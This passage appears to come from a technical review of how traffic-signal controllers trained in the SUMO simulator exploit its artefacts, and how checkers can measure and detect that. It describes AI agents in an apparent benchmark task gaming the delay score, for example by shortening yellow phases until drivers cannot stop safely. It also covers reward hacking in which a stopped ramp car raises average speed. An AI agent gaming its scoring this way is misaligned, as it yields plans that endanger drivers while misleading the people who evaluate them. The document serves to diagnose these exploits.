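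The agent broke no rules, since the task description judges plans by the traffic they produce, not by whether they look conventional. This is still a documented exploit of the simulator. However, the agent found the exploit by writing and testing signal plans, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning usually couldn't do the same because it normally picks from a list of conflict-free phases. Signal hardware on the street would also block conflicting greens. The exception is the permissive left turn, which conflicts with oncoming traffic but appears in many ordinary phase lists.

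### Shortening the yellow

The yellow light has to last long enough that a driver who is too close to stop can still reach the stop line before red. Take a car travelling at speed v whose driver needs t seconds to react and then brakes at rate b. It needs vt + v²/2b metres to stop, and during a yellow of y seconds it can cover vy metres. Every driver can do one or the other only if

y ≥ t + v/2b

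For a car travelling at 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and comfortable braking of 3 metres per second squared, the yellow has to last at least 3.3 seconds. If it lasts only 1.5 seconds, a car between 21 and 46 metres from the line when the light changes can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the red.

SUMO prints an "emergency braking" warning when these cars brake hard. Cars that get past the line may still be inside the junction when the cross street turns green, but its drivers wait for them. A shorter yellow therefore gives the simulated junction more green time with very little penalty, and a score based on delay improves. Counting emergency braking warnings per phase change is a quick test for this exploit.

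Another agent in the RSI-Bench task worked this out after 29 attempts with adaptive control. It went back to the city's original fixed plan and capped the transition phases between greens at shorter and shorter lengths. These are the costs on the heavier visible traffic:

| Longest transition phase allowed | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| As in the original plan | 41.97 |
| 6 s | 41.02 |
| 4 s | 39.76 |
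| 2 s | 38.51 |
| 1.5 s | 38.25 |
| 1 s | 38.45 |

About 60% of the saving came from the 4-second cap, which might be acceptable at some real junctions. The other 40% came from cutting the transitions further, which left many drivers too little time to stop. The final plan, with the 1.5-second cap, scored 0.939 on the hidden traffic, slightly better than the max-pressure reference at 0.945 (lower is better). If 40% of the plan's improvement from 1.0 also came from unsafe transitions, an acceptable version would score about 0.963, which is worse than the reference.

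This exploit, too, is documented only for AI agents that could edit the signal plan. Learned controllers can rarely set the length of the yellow. For example, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), which models a junction in Kuwait, fixes the clearance times and the order of the phases, so the controller can learn only the length of the greens.

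A fixed yellow can still be too short, like the two-second one in *SPOTting the Future*. According to SUMO-RL's *Traffic Signal* page, the class that runs the signals also doesn't currently support all-red phases. The cross street therefore gets its green the moment the yellow ends, and the simulated drivers have to let the last cars out of the junction.

### Making simulated drivers less careful

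Making simulated drivers less careful can show how much a controller depends on careful driving. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) did this in SUMO by raising the probability that a driver ignores conflicting vehicles already in the junction. It tested controllers at an invented four-arm junction and a real one in Cologne, both with permissive left turns.

Their own method, SafeLight, adds safety rules from the US signal timing manual. For example, a left turn should not be permissive if oncoming traffic is too fast. One version, SafeLight-Act, overrides the controller whenever it chooses an unsafe phase, and turns the left-turn light red. SafeLight-R instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, and SafeLight-Loss adds one to the error that the neural network learns to minimise. In one set of tests at the invented junction, averaged over ten runs, they found:

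| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3DQN (learned, delay only) | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight-Act | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight-R | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Fixed timing | 27.38 | 7.0 |

The learned controller optimized only for delay cut delay by 61% compared with fixed timing, but had 3.5 times as many collisions. SafeLight-R had no collisions and kept about two-thirds of the reduction in delay. This suggests that roughly a third of the original reduction came from left turns that were safe only because SUMO's drivers are so careful. The estimate is rough because the SafeLight versions in this test used a different learning algorithm from 3DQN. In separate tests that added the override to 3DQN itself, collisions fell by 94% at the invented junction and by 86% at the one in Cologne.

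False alarms probably don't explain these differences. If tight geometry were producing collisions at a steady rate, SafeLight-R would have had some too, though perhaps fewer, since it let fewer conflicting vehicles into the junction together. The counts are useful for comparing controllers under the same setting, but they can't predict crashes on a real street, because they depend on how often the simulated drivers ignore each other, which Du and colleagues deliberately set too high.

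The override should have prevented every collision, but a few remained, and all of them involved a yellow light. In some, a left-turning car had entered on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In others, a car that entered on yellow was still in the junction when its light turned red, and a vehicle from a conflicting stream hit it. An adequate clearance time could prevent collisions like these, but rules about which streams may have green together can't.

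These results don't show that 3DQN had learned to rely on careful drivers. It may have let more cars turn left across oncoming traffic simply because that reduced delay, without adapting to how the drivers reacted. It would help to train the same controller once with careful drivers and once with careless ones, then compare how often each version uses permissive turns.

Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) took a stricter precaution in *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*. They trained a simulated self-driving car to cross junctions without signals, also in SUMO, and set all the other cars to ignore it, so that none would brake to avoid a collision. Otherwise, they explain, the car could learn to pull out and rely on the others to brake. They expected this exploit, but the precaution doesn't show that it had occurred.

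The same setting would be too harsh for testing a signal controller. Real drivers usually wait for a car that is still clearing the junction, so a controller that occasionally depends on this isn't necessarily dangerous. A moderate probability, as in SafeLight, gives a more useful test, especially if the checker tries several values and sees whether the ranking of the controllers changes.

### Stopped vehicles that the reward misses

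The reward can also leave out vehicles on internal lanes. If the reward adds up the queues on the approach lanes, a car that crosses the stop line and gets stuck in the middle of the junction no longer counts.

Suppose the exit of a main road is full and will clear in T seconds. At least three cars are waiting on the main road's approach, and the user has switched off the rule that keeps drivers out of a blocked junction. The cross street is empty and has a green light, and a car arrives there every 20 seconds. The best plan is to keep the cross street green until the exit clears.

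The controller could instead switch to the main road early. Three cars then roll into the junction and stop there. They stand still for T seconds either way, but the reward doesn't count them inside the junction, so counted waiting falls by 3T vehicle-seconds. The cross-street cars can't get past them, so a queue builds on the cross street and adds T²/40 vehicle-seconds. If the exit takes 60 seconds to clear, the early switch removes 180 vehicle-seconds from the count and adds 90, so the reward improves by 90 vehicle-seconds even though real waiting increases by 90.

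Switching early increases the controller's reward when 3T is greater than T²/40, which is true if the exit clears in less than two minutes. If the cross street already has a queue of three or more cars, switching early never increases the reward, because it blocks at least as many cars as it hides. The exploit is therefore most likely where a busy road with a jammed exit crosses a quiet one.

SUMO-RL's default reward probably misses cars stuck inside the junction. According to the *sumo rl* page, the reward counts the waiting time of "all approaching vehicles", and a car in the middle of the junction is no longer approaching. The default state also leaves out the interior, so the controller gets no information about those cars. Other parts of the documentation are less clear. For example, one function counts vehicles "halting in the intersection", which may or may not include the interior.

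A checker can find out whether the reward covers the inside of the junction by printing the names of the lanes that the reward function adds up. In SUMO, the names of internal lanes start with a colon, so if none of the printed names do, the reward leaves out the interior. Adding the internal lanes to the list fixes the omission.

With SUMO's default settings, the controller has little opportunity to hide cars inside the junction, because drivers don't enter a junction they can't leave. The main exception is left-turning cars waiting for a gap, and there are usually only one or two of these. The risk grows if a user lets drivers block the junction to make the simulation more realistic but keeps the old reward. There is no documented case yet of a controller learning this exploit. It should be easier to catch than the others, because travel time includes time spent stuck in the junction. A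 controller that hides cars there would get a good reward in training but poor travel times in evaluation.

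## Counting the vehicles that the score leaves out

A car that can't enter the simulated network may be missing from both the travel time and the reward, unlike a car stuck inside a junction. Other cars are on the road but queue beyond the detectors' range, so the controller's state and reward leave them out. In the Ingolstadt simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, these omissions were large enough to change which controllers performed better.

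### Vehicles waiting outside the network

A vehicle needs a free stretch of road to start its trip. If there is none at its scheduled departure time, SUMO puts it in an insertion queue and tries again in later steps. This queue takes up no road space, so it can grow without blocking anything. SUMO records the wait as `departDelay` and starts counting travel time only when the vehicle enters the road.

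SUMO's output options determine whether these vehicles count. By default, SUMO writes a trip record only when a vehicle arrives, so an average over the records covers only completed trips. The option `--tripinfo-output.write-unfinished` adds vehicles still in the network at the end of the run, and `--tripinfo-output.write-undeparted` adds those that never entered. Jakob Erdmann, a SUMO developer, suggested both on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list in December 2022, to a user who wanted to measure total delay. With teleporting off, the stranded side-street cars in the earlier example never finish their trips, so they count only if the user sets `write-unfinished`.

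Two averages need to be kept apart. Let S be the scheduled vehicles and A the ones that entered. For vehicle i, let dᵢ be the scheduled departure, eᵢ the moment of entry, and aᵢ the arrival, or the end of the scored period if the vehicle hasn't arrived by then. Then

network travel time = (1/|A|) · Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ), summed over A

traveller travel time = (1/|S|) · Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ), summed over S

A controller that keeps vehicles out of the network improves its network travel time because the time those vehicles spend waiting isn't counted and the vehicles that do get in have emptier roads. Traveller travel time includes the wait outside, so it removes most of this advantage.

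### The same runs on two measures

In the Ingolstadt simulations, 4,240 vehicles are due to depart in just under an hour. Nguyen and colleagues ran each controller 25 times, using five sets of incidents with five random seeds each. The averages, in order of network travel time, were:

| Controller | Never inserted | Network travel time (s) | Traveller travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 193 | 227.0 | 309.5 |
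| GNN-MPC | 12 | 228.6 | 232.8 |
| MPLight | 162 | 270.9 | 339.5 |
| FMA2C | 29 | 287.7 | 313.4 |
| IDQN | 20 | 303.3 | 307.9 |
| IPPO | 25 | 312.3 | 322.7 |
| Fixed-Time | 27 | 321.7 | 332.8 |
| CoSLight | 44 | 467.9 | 477.1 |

MaxPressure and GNN-MPC are indistinguishable on network travel time, with GNN-MPC faster in 14 of the 25 paired runs. When the measure is traveller travel time, GNN-MPC is 76.7 seconds faster, and it was faster in all 25 runs.

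The difference comes from the time vehicles spent waiting to enter the network. Multiplying the averages by the number of vehicles gives about 1,312,000 vehicle-seconds for all scheduled vehicles under MaxPressure. The 4,047 vehicles that entered spent about 919,000 of those inside the network. The other 394,000 or so, 30% of the total, were spent in the insertion queue. For GNN-MPC, the queue's share is about 2%. Most of GNN-MPC's 12 missing vehicles were unavoidable, because in one of the five sets of incidents, 45 vehicles couldn't enter under any controller, an average of nine per run.

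MPLight, a learned controller, drops further in the ranking than MaxPressure, from third on network travel time to seventh on traveller travel time. It is 51 seconds faster than the fixed plan on the first measure but about seven seconds slower on the second, even though nobody had tuned that plan to the demand. Network travel time alone would have made MPLight look like a clear improvement.

Network travel time is a poor basis for comparing controllers when they let in different numbers of vehicles. This wasn't a problem in the study's grid network, where every vehicle got in and the two measures never differed by more than 0.2 seconds.

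Traveller travel time can also understate delays near the end of a simulation. A vehicle due to depart one minute before the end can add at most 60 seconds, however long it would have waited, which favours controllers that leave more traffic unserved. To measure this effect, Nguyen and colleagues dropped all vehicles scheduled in the last 240 seconds. GNN-MPC's lead over every other controller grew, but by no more than 7%.

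None of this shows that a controller had learned to keep vehicles out. MaxPressure is a fixed, untrained rule, so its good network travel time is misleading but not a learned exploit. The evidence from the learned controllers is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues trained each one once with incidents and once without, then compared the two versions over 35 runs. The two versions of FMA2C had almost the same network travel time, but the one trained without incidents left 87 more vehicles outside per run, and its traveller travel time was 30 seconds longer. Training can therefore change how many vehicles a policy keeps out without noticeably changing the usual score.

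The version of CoSLight without incident training left out even more vehicles, 320 per run. But its network travel time was also over 100 seconds longer than the other version's, so it was probably just controlling traffic badly. The number of never-inserted vehicles would be evidence of a learned exploit only if it rose along with the reward during training.

### Queues that start behind the detectors

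Most of the controllers in the study receive measurements only from the lanes at the stop line, up to 200 metres back. On the grid, these lanes are at least 273 metres long, so the measurements cover the full 200 metres. In Ingolstadt, 154 of the 158 lanes are shorter than 200 metres, and the median length is 24 metres. Many are turning bays, so the measurements leave out any queue that continues behind them.

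A lane of 24 metres holds about three cars. Suppose 30 cars are queuing to use it, while eight cars wait on a longer lane of the crossing road and both exits are clear. MaxPressure compares three cars with eight and gives green to the crossing road. It keeps giving green to that road until fewer than three cars are left there, no matter how many more join the queue for the short lane. If the short lane is near the edge of the network, the queue soon reaches the start of the entry road, and SUMO can't insert any more vehicles there.

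Something like this seems to have happened in Ingolstadt. Under MaxPressure, 46.7% of the stopped vehicles in the network, or about 60% measured by length, stood upstream of the measured lanes. Nguyen and colleagues also split the total delay by the road on which each vehicle was due to enter. Entries with short lanes and queues behind them accounted for GNN-MPC's whole average lead over MaxPressure of 76.7 seconds per traveller, and one badly served entry alone accounted for slightly more than all of it. GNN-MPC had clearly less delay at 7 of the 67 approaches and clearly more at 17.

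The study then tested the effect of letting a controller measure further back. MaxPressure-U adds to MaxPressure a count of the vehicles standing upstream of the lanes, up to 300 metres from the stop line. GNN-MPC has this count by default, so the study compared it with a version that lacks the count.

| Controller | Upstream count | Never inserted | Completed in time | Still inside at the end | Network travel time (s) | Traveller travel time (s) |
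|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | No | 193.0 | 3,753.0 | 241.8 | 227.0 | 309.5 |
| MaxPressure-U | Yes | 14.7 | 3,839.7 | 335.3 | 262.5 | 268.2 |
| GNN-MPC (No Upstream) | No | 173.6 | 3,794.4 | 226.8 | 228.7 | 306.1 |
| GNN-MPC | Yes | 12.4 | 3,957.8 | 219.2 | 228.6 | 232.8 |

(The rows fall about 50 vehicles short of 4,240 because the simulation ran for 43 more seconds, in which some vehicles finished too late to count as completed in time.)

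Adding the upstream count to MaxPressure let 178 more vehicles enter the network and cut traveller travel time by 41.3 seconds, but network travel time rose by 35.5 seconds because the roads were fuller. For GNN-MPC, traveller travel time fell by 73.4 seconds and network travel time barely changed. A developer who judged the extra detectors by network travel time would have rejected them for MaxPressure and seen no reason to add them to GNN-MPC.

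MaxPressure's gain left many drivers worse off. Only about half of the extra vehicles completed their trips in time, and total delay clearly rose at 27 approaches and clearly fell at only two. But MaxPressure removed more delay at those two approaches than it added everywhere else.

In the study, the version of GNN-MPC without the upstream count comes closest to showing an exploit of the blind spot. It plans ahead to minimize an objective that omits the hidden queues, and it leaves 14 times as many vehicles outside as the full version does. But MaxPressure, which doesn't plan ahead, leaves about as many outside. The lack of a queue measurement is therefore enough to explain the result, even if the controller has no tendency to push vehicles to where they aren't counted.

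A large hidden queue does not prove an exploit either. Even under the full GNN-MPC, 40.5% of stopped vehicles stood upstream of the lanes, because the lanes are so short. The controllers differed more clearly when no incident was active, with 43.3% of stopped vehicles hidden under MaxPressure, 26.0% under GNN-MPC and 23.1% under MaxPressure-U.

### Which omission follows the controller onto the street

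The insertion queue exists only in the simulator. On a real street, the 193 vehicles that MaxPressure left outside would be standing on the road into the modelled area. In a single lane they would stretch back about 1.4 kilometres, probably through other junctions. The controller might well serve that entry just as poorly, but its average would still look good only if the trial left out those waiting drivers by timing vehicles from the same boundary as the simulator.

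Lengthening the entry roads in the simulated network can remove most of this artefact before any trial. The waiting vehicles then enter, queue on the road and count toward network travel time. This corrects the score but not the controller's measurements, since the queue may still be out of range of its detectors.

A blind spot in the detectors is different because the real junction has it too, so both the behaviour and its apparent benefit carry over. Good simulation practice can even preserve the blind spot. For their Manchester junction, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues limited the controller's data to what the site's four camera-based sensors could supply, which is sensible because a controller trained on data the street can't provide is unlikely to work there. But the limit should apply only to the controller. The simulator has the position of every vehicle in the network, so the score can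 cover all of them. On the street, someone has to measure the traffic the detectors miss separately, for example with a camera further back or with travel times from vehicles that cross a wider area.

Extra detectors also have limits. The upstream counts in Ingolstadt gave the number of standing vehicles on an approach, but not which way each would turn, because drivers hadn't yet chosen a lane at that point. The detectors also didn't measure queues more than 300 metres back.

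### A bad reward in a simulator that works correctly

A reward can go wrong even if it includes every vehicle and the simulator moves them all realistically. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, a car stops on the highway ramp to raise the average speed. This exploit doesn't depend on teleporting, a missing junction interior or an insertion queue. The average includes the stopped car, but the high speeds of many other cars outweigh its speed of zero.

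A simplified calculation shows when stopping pays. Suppose N cars travel on the highway at speed v, and letting one ramp car merge slows everyone by a fraction s. If the car merges, the average speed is (1 − s)v. If it stops, the average is Nv/(N + 1). Stopping therefore scores better when

s > 1/(N + 1)

With 20 cars on the highway, avoiding a slowdown of just 5% is enough to offset the speed lost by stopping one car. Average travel time would not reward this for long, because every second the stopped car waits adds a second to the total.

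A signal controller with the same reward could do this by holding a ramp or a small side road at red. In a simulator, the insertion queue could then distort the average further. Once the ramp is full, later cars can't enter, so the average leaves them out instead of counting them as zeros.

Pan and colleagues also tried a reward that measured speed only near the merge, as a detector with limited range would. Again, when the neural networks grew past a certain size, their behaviour changed and their performance on the true objective, short commutes with little acceleration, dropped sharply.

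Checking the reward against ordinary traffic would not have caught the problem. *Correlated Proxies* first ran the merge with a standard model of human driving and found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes. This relationship no longer held once a policy was trained to maximise speed. The policy's true reward, which is based on commute time, fell to −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the human-like driving. A reward that tracks travel time in recorded traffic therefore needs checking again on the traffic that the trained controller produces.

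The same study partly fixed the problem by penalising the policy for causing situations that were rare under human-like driving, such as a car standing on the ramp indefinitely. With the best setting, the true reward rose to −1,150, close to the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward. The equivalent for signals would be to penalise a controller for causing traffic conditions very different from those under the existing plan, though this could also block real improvements.

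Another option is to add the missing quantity to the reward. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025), a survey, describes a merging reward that combines average speed with a penalty for the average queue on the ramp. This rewards the policy for letting cars merge, but the penalty covers only the part of the queue that is measured. If the ramp holds ten cars and the queue is measured only on the ramp, an eleventh car waiting behind them does not increase the penalty.

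### The figures to ask for

Anyone checking a controller should ask for five counts from each run: how many vehicles were due to depart, entered, completed their trips, were still inside at the end, and never got in. They have to satisfy

scheduled = completed + still inside + never inserted

The number of vehicles that entered is the number that completed their trips plus the number still inside. The scheduled number should come from the input file, because SUMO's output may not account for every vehicle. With the option `--max-depart-delay`, SUMO discards vehicles that have waited too long to enter, and according to a to-do note in its source code documentation, these deletions are "not reported anywhere". If the counts don't add up, this option is one of the first things to check for.

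The `count` field on SUMO's *Statistic Output* page gives the number of vehicles included in the trip statistics. If it equals the number of completed trips, the averages leave out every vehicle that hasn't finished its trip. A simpler way to compare two runs with the same scheduled vehicles is to add `totalTravelTime` and `totalDepartDelay` for each run. Dividing that sum by the number of scheduled vehicles gives a figure close to travellers' average travel time.

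Published studies often omit these counts, but rough arithmetic can show when they matter. In the busiest Manchester scenario, 2,400 vehicles an hour arrived at a junction that could serve about 2,117. After half an hour, that should leave a queue of around 140 vehicles and an average delay of more than 100 seconds. Yet Cabrejas Egea and colleagues report average waits of 14 to 29 seconds for nearly all their controllers, including a conventional one. The junction's capacity may have been higher than estimated, and their measure counts only time spent standing still. The average may also leave out vehicles waiting to enter. The paper doesn't report how many vehicles entered, which would help settle the question.

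Finally, the checker should ask for the longest wait for each movement (each permitted path from one road to another). In the side-street example, stranding ten cars looked like good timing in the average, but the longest wait would have been an hour with teleporting off.

This figure has to be calculated, because a SUMO trip record gives one total waiting time for the whole trip. The checker splits that total by junction using the vehicle trajectories, then adds each vehicle's time outside the network to the first movement on its planned route. If a vehicle is still waiting when the run ends, the figure is only a lower limit, and the table should mark it as such.

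## Measuring how much of a gain depends on an artefact

Counts of removed, colliding and missing vehicles show whether an artefact could have raised a controller's score. To measure the gain in seconds, a checker has to run the same controller again with the artefact switched off. Comparing it with a controller trained without the artefact helps to tell whether training made the first controller depend on the artefact.

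### Switching one artefact off

Let J be a cost, such as traveller travel time, averaged over a fixed set of runs. "On" means the simulator as the developers used it in training, and "off" means the same simulator with one artefact removed. Let b be a baseline, such as the junction's existing fixed plan, and p the policy trained with the artefact on. Then

apparent gain = J_on(b) − J_on(p)

remaining gain = J_off(b) − J_off(p)

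dependent share = (apparent gain − remaining gain) / apparent gain

These need four sets of runs but no training. Estimating learned reliance takes a further policy, p0, trained from scratch in the same way as p but with the artefact off:

learned reliance ≈ J_off(p) − J_off(p0)

Here is an invented example, with costs in seconds per traveller:

| Controller | Artefact on | Artefact off |
|---|---|---|
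| Baseline b | 180 | 184 |
| Policy p, trained with the artefact on | 140 | 166 |
| Policy p0, trained with the artefact off | not yet run | 148 |

The gain falls from 40 seconds to 18, so the dependent share is 22/40, or 55%. The baseline gets 4 seconds slower without the artefact, and the subtraction removes this slowdown, which is unrelated to p. The reliance estimate is 166 − 148 = 18 seconds, which equals the remaining gain only by coincidence. Training with the artefact off would have given a gain of 36 seconds in the off setting instead of 18.

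It is also worth running p0 with the artefact on, since this needs no more training. Suppose the result is 145 seconds. Then p is better with the artefact on and p0 is better with it off, as expected if p had specialised. If p0 were better in both settings, the 18 seconds might only be due to the second training run going better.

A policy can depend heavily on an artefact and still be an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as optimising a stand-in reward and doing worse than a base policy on the true reward. If we take J_off as the true cost and the fixed plan as the base policy, p is not reward hacking by this definition, because it still beats the plan by 18 seconds.

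The cost has to include every scheduled vehicle, because with removal off, queues can reach the entry roads and keep vehicles out. These are the changes for the off runs in SUMO, to make one at a time:

| Artefact | Change for the off runs |
|---|---|
| Removal of stuck vehicles | `--time-to-teleport -1` |
| Removal after collisions | `--collision.action warn` |
| No junction interior | Rebuild the network with internal lanes |
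| Drivers who never block a junction | `--default.junctions.keep-clear false` |
| Short yellow | Use the real clearance time |
| Very careful drivers | Raise the chance that they ignore vehicles in the junction |
| Score that leaves out the wait to enter | Recalculate the score from the same runs |

Every run should log its removals and collisions, partly to confirm that the switch worked. An ablation can fail to remove everything it is meant to remove. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of their GNN-MPC controller that was meant to have no incident information, but on the grid network it still received some through their lane occupancy calculation.

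### Pairing the runs

Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2026), in their paper on *sumoITScontrol*, a collection of standard controllers for SUMO, warn that small reported improvements may lie within the simulator's random variation. They recommend repeated runs and statistical tests, but many studies rely on a single run or report no variance.

Pairing the repeated runs makes the comparison more precise without adding runs. Each pair uses the same vehicles, departure times and random seed, so both controllers are tested on the same easy or difficult hour. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes the same idea for robots, where synchronising the random numbers makes the results rise and fall together, so their difference varies less.

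Suppose a controller's average travel time varies between runs with a standard deviation of 12 seconds. The difference between two controllers in unrelated runs then has a standard deviation of 17 seconds. If pairing gives the two averages a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation drops to 5.4 seconds, and ten pairs are as informative as 100 unrelated pairs. The correlation will be lower in heavy traffic, where one different signal decision soon leads to different queues.

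For the dependent share, the checker calculates the drop in gain separately for each demand and seed:

drop = [J_on(b) − J_on(p)] − [J_off(b) − J_off(p)]

The average drop, with its confidence interval, is more reliable than the dependent share, which can vary widely when the apparent gain is small. For example, IDQN beat MaxPressure by only 1.6 seconds in Ingolstadt, so a one-second change in the remaining gain would move the dependent share by about 60 percentage points.

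Runs that share a traffic scenario are not fully independent either. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of difference between differences to compare how much the upstream queue counts helped two controllers. The counts cut GNN-MPC's travel time by 32.1 seconds more than MaxPressure's. Treating the 25 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 17.6–46.6 seconds. But the runs cover only five sets of incidents, and when they allowed for this, the interval widened to 4.3–59.8 seconds.

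### What published results allow

No published study appears to have tested the same trained signal controller with teleporting, or any other removal rule, switched on and then off. T-REX and the same group's 2026 study used opposite settings but also differ in other ways. However, published data are enough to calculate how much of a gain depends on each of two other simplifications.

One is the score that leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting to enter. Since only the formula changes, the same runs supply both values. For the Ingolstadt simulations, with the fixed plan as the baseline, the averages published by Nguyen and colleagues give:

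| Controller | Gain, network travel time (s) | Gain, traveller travel time (s) | Dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 94.7 | 23.3 | 75% |
| GNN-MPC | 93.1 | 100.0 | −7% |
| MPLight | 50.8 | −6.7 | 113% |
| FMA2C | 34.0 | 19.4 | 43% |
| IDQN | 18.4 | 24.9 | −35% |
| IPPO | 9.4 | 10.1 | −7% |

(CoSLight was slower than the fixed plan on both measures, so it has no gain to divide.)

A share above 100% means the controller is worse than the baseline once the score includes everyone, and a negative share means the usual score understated its gain. MaxPressure, which involves no training, has a share of 75%, so a large share does not by itself show that a controller learned to rely on the artefact.

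The other simplification is that most training simulations contain no crashes or breakdowns. On the grid network, Nguyen and colleagues ran every controller with and without incidents, using the same demand and seeds. The incident-free simulator is the "on" setting. In it, IDQN averaged 146.5 seconds and MaxPressure 161.2, an apparent gain of 14.7 seconds. Incidents added 27.0 seconds to MaxPressure's average and 103.3 to IDQN's, which left IDQN 61.6 seconds behind. The dependent share is 519%. A single scenario, E3, accounts for more than four-fifths of IDQN's added time.

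This version of IDQN had trained without incidents, so it may have specialised in undisturbed traffic. If so, a version trained with incidents, used here as p0, should do better when there are incidents. Instead, p0 did far worse, averaging 397.2 seconds against 204.1 over 70 runs, 65 of which had incidents. The reliance estimate is therefore about −193 seconds. However, IDQN got worse as it trained with incidents, so p0 was a poor controller and the comparison reveals little about whether the first version had specialised.

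The Ingolstadt results look more like what one would expect. The version trained with incidents averaged 315.2 seconds and the other 450.7, which gives a reliance estimate of 135.5 seconds. The published standard error is 15.2 seconds, but it covers only the variation between evaluation runs. Each version was trained only once, so luck in training could account for some of the difference.

### Why the numbers can mislead

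Gridlock is the most likely problem when the artefact is vehicle removal. If a network locks up, J_off depends mainly on when it locked up and how long the run continued. A baseline that locks up can also make a learned controller look excellent. In T-REX, where teleporting was off, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a travel time of 243 seconds for IDQN on the Ingolstadt network in its best stretch of training. This was 308 seconds shorter than the time for MaxPressure, which had probably locked up, but only 52 seconds shorter than the time for the fixed plan. Using at least two baselines is therefore safer.

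Some gridlock is preventable. SUMO's documentation recommends correcting junction priorities, signal timings or demand, and suggests setting `departLane="best"` so that vehicles don't start in the wrong lane just before a junction. Changing how SUMO routes vehicles, as Laval and Zhou did, can also help, but it makes the test easier. If some runs still lock up, the checker should report how many under each controller. A run that locks up only under p has to stay in the average, because p may have caused the gridlock.

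Exempting only vehicles held at a red light from the teleport rule may work better than turning removal off altogether. SUMO would still clear a jam between several junctions, but it would no longer remove a car that the controller had never served. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar exemption for vehicles caught in an incident.

Unfamiliar traffic can also inflate the dependent share. When removal is on during training, no car ever waits for 20 minutes. With removal off, the policy's inputs may go far beyond the range it trained on, and it may then control the signals badly even if it never relied on removal. If the same traffic could occur on the street, the cause hardly matters for deciding whether to deploy p, but it still matters for deciding whether p learned an exploit.

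One way to separate the two is to look at what p did before SUMO removed the first vehicle. If a paired run is fully reproducible, the on and off versions are identical up to that point, because the rule has not yet had any effect. p is therefore still in familiar traffic. If it kept an empty main road green during that time while a car waited on the side street, the unusual conditions that came later can't be the reason. Full reproducibility requires a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, or one whose random choices come from a fixed seed.

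Another remedy is to let p continue training with the artefact off. Nguyen and colleagues used this design in T-REX, where controllers trained first without incidents and then with them. Rapid recovery would suggest that p mostly lacked experience without the artefact. A policy whose whole strategy relied on the artefact would probably take longer to recover, but a simple habit can also disappear quickly, so recovery speed is only weak evidence.

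Artefacts can interact. Suppose that p has a gain of 40 seconds with all the artefacts present. Turning off removal alone reduces the gain to 30 seconds, and letting drivers block the junction alone reduces it to 36. Making both changes reduces it to 12. The separate effects add up to 14 seconds, but the joint effect is 28, because nothing now clears the blockages that drivers cause. Removal accounts for 10 seconds if the checker turns it off first and 24 if last. Both figures are correct, so both belong in the result. Three artefacts give eight combinations, and testing them all is manageable because none requires retraining.

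The reliance estimate is especially sensitive to variation between training runs. Suppose results have a standard deviation of 10 seconds across policies that differ only in their training seed. The difference between one p and one p0 then has a standard deviation of 14 seconds, so an estimate of 18 seconds could easily be due to chance. With five policies of each kind, the standard error falls to 6.3 seconds, and the same estimate becomes fairly convincing.

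Nguyen and colleagues repeated training five times in T-REX and measured how much performance changed from one training episode to the next. For IDQN on the grid, the mean squared change in travel time was 7.3 without incidents and 814.7 with them. Taking square roots gives typical changes of about 3 and 29 seconds. Some of the larger figure comes from the incidents themselves, which differed between episodes, but performance still depends a great deal on which episode's policy the developers keep. The rule for choosing it should be the same for p and p0, because p has an unfair advantage if it is the best of ten attempts and p0 is the only attempt.

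Finally, the off setting may be no more realistic than the on setting. Without any removal, two simulated cars can block each other for an hour, so J_off does not predict performance on the street. Testing p under several plausible off settings addresses this problem. These could include a much longer threshold, the exemption for red lights, and no removal. If p beats the baseline in all of them, the exact choice matters little. If the sign of the gain changes between settings, the result depends on a modelling assumption that only better data from the junction could settle.

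### Over-fitting to the sampled simulators

In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) treat the same worry more formally in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a family of simulators that differ in parameters such as mass and friction, and train on n simulators drawn at random from it. For traffic, the parameters could be drivers' reaction times or the share of cars turning left.

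Let V(θ) be the expected reward of a policy with parameters θ, averaged over the whole family, and V̂ₙ(θ) its average over the n sampled simulators. V is a reward, so unlike J, higher is better. The "simulation optimisation bias" is

bias = E[max V̂ₙ(θ)] − max V(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all policies and E averages over the possible samples. The bias can't be negative. In any sample, the policy that is best there scores at least as high as the policy that is best over the whole family. The latter's average score over many samples is its true value, max V(θ), so the average of the sample maxima can't be lower.

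For example, suppose that two policies both truly save 20 seconds, but that in a small sample each appears 3 seconds better or worse than it is, independently and with equal probability. In three samples out of four, at least one of them appears to save 23 seconds. A developer who always picks the better-looking policy will report an average saving of 21.5 seconds, a bias of 1.5 seconds. This bias comes entirely from choosing a policy and scoring it on the same sample, since the simulator in this example has no systematic fault.

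Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require the best policy for the whole family. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate how far a candidate policy c is from the best one:

true gap: G(c) = max V(θ) − V(c)

estimated gap: Ĝₙ(c) = max V̂ₙ(θ) − V̂ₙ(c)

If c trained on other simulators, the estimated gap exceeds the true gap on average by exactly the bias, though it can fall below the true gap in individual samples. The estimate tends to shrink as n grows.

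Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses this bound to determine when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several reference policies on fresh sets, each starting from the candidate. It compares each reference policy with the candidate on the simulators that reference policy was trained on, using synchronised seeds. If a reference policy does worse than the candidate, SPOTA checks the others for a better one and, if there is none, sets the difference to zero.

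Next, SPOTA resamples these differences many times to obtain an upper confidence limit for the average gap:

U = 2Ḡ − Q_α

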